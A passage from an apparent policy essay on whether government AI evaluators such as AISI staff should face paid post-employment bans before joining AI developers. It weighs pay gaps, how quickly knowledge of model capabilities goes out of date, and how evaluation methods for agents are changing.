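The pay gap between AI developers and government evaluators is probably larger than the roughly 13% gap between nuclear engineers at power generators and those in the federal government. Shares in a developer could add far more than that to a researcher's pay, although the typical gap can't be worked out from individual examples. Some people accept the lower pay, such as Xander Davies, who chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco and leads its team that attacks models' safeguards. A long ban on working for developers after leaving could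 make that choice less attractive to someone who expected to move to industry eventually.

But the ban might not need to be long, because inside knowledge of AI seems to go out of date quickly. AISI found that recent open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A secret about what a new model can do may therefore lose much of its commercial value within a year. A paid wait of about six months, like Finland's, would delay the use of fresh secrets, and might suit AI evaluators better than it suits nuclear regulators.

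Some of what an evaluator learns would last longer than that. She would still know her former colleagues and how they design their tests, and she could help a developer prepare for those tests. But testing methods are also changing. Kapoor explained that evaluators used to check only an AI agent's final result, such as whether it had booked the right flight, but now need to examine every step it took. An evaluator who spent a year away could miss such changes and be less useful to either side when she returned.
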